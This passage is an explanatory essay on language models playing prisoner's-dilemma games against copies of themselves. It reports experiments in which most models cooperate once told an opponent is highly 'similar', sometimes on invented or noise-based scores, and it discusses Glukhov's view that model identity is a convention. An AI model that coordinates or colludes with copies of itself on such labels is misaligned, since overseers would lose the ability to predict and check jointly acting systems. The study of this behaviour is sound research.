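Suppose a tester gives both models 200 differently worded versions of the game. The base model cooperates in 100, and the copy also cooperates in 90 of those. The base model defects in the other 100, and the copy also defects in 80 of those. The sum is 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.9, so an evidential reasoner would cooperate in games worded like these.

This takes far less testing than a search for rare disagreements. If q were only 5/7, nine independent tests would all match less than 5% of the time. A few dozen tests in the right game can therefore be better evidence than a million ordinary prompts. A causal decision theorist would still defect, whatever the value of q.

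### Telling models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that the other player's decision-making was some percentage "similar to yours", from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

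| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating, a point they reached between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, with slowly rising cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then fell to zero |
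| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that defection is the better choice for both players and that both would see this.

In their written reasoning, the models usually cited their own scores and rarely the players' combined score. Cooperation in these experiments therefore seems to have come from expecting similar choices, not from the concern for others that Schwarz proposes. The models also responded to the payoffs. When the researchers gave each player 3 extra points if their opponent cooperated, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

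But a similarity percentage doesn't have one clear meaning. Many models took 60% to mean that the other player would copy their choice 60% of the time and otherwise decide independently, usually by defecting. On that reading, cooperating scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better. A few models took it to mean that the other player would make the opposite choice the remaining 40% of the time. Cooperating then still scores 1.2, but defecting scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The threshold for cooperating is 50% on the first reading and 75% on the second. Neither threshold can be compared with 5/7, which comes from a game with different payoffs.

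The researchers stated these percentages without measuring anything. Some models cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even then, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

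Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for pairs of models from their answers to benchmark questions. They first based the scores on the share of matching answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The models averaged 1.02 points in the game, close to the payoff for mutual defection. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning on the same test and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The models and the game were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers obtained the score.

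A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of what the other player will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues warn that it may otherwise work "merely as a persuasive label". Matching answers to exam questions or personality tests would count as evidence only if they were shown to predict matching choices in the game. For a base model and its copy, a tester can measure those choices directly. The test prompts should include the score, because stating it can change what both models do. If two models each cooperate because they read "100% similar", the claim looks true even if someone invented the number.

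### Model identity as a convention

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that no property of a trained model settles whether it is the same model as another. People have to choose a standard of sameness, and he asks them to state it. For example, a compressed model may count as the same as the original under a standard that tolerates small differences in behaviour, but not under one that compares weights.

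Glukhov considers three ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to count models as the same if they behave the same. He answers that tests cover a finite number of inputs, so they can only prove that two models differ.

Another view identifies a model with its internal structure. But many different sets of weights compute the same function, so Glukhov argues that anyone comparing weights must first say which differences to ignore. The last view relies on controlling and documenting training. He replies that developers still have to decide when two training runs produce the same model, and when a change updates a model rather than replacing it.

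These arguments are strongest for models that differ in their weights and are too large to verify formally. For small networks, formal verification can sometimes prove that two models make the same choice on every input in a range, which testing cannot do. If two models have identical weights and run on the same software and hardware, they compute the same function, and no test is needed to show it.

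The EU's AI Act requires "identification and traceability" of certain AI systems, and Glukhov argues that regulators should state the standard for that identification. How closely two models must match depends on the purpose. A regulator tracing a faulty system may need to know exactly which weights file was running. A bank replacing its loan model with a compressed copy needs the two to agree on nearly all of its applicants, and on every possible application if someone might exploit a difference. A model deciding whether to cooperate with its copy can differ from it much more overall, but the two must act alike in the game they are about to play.
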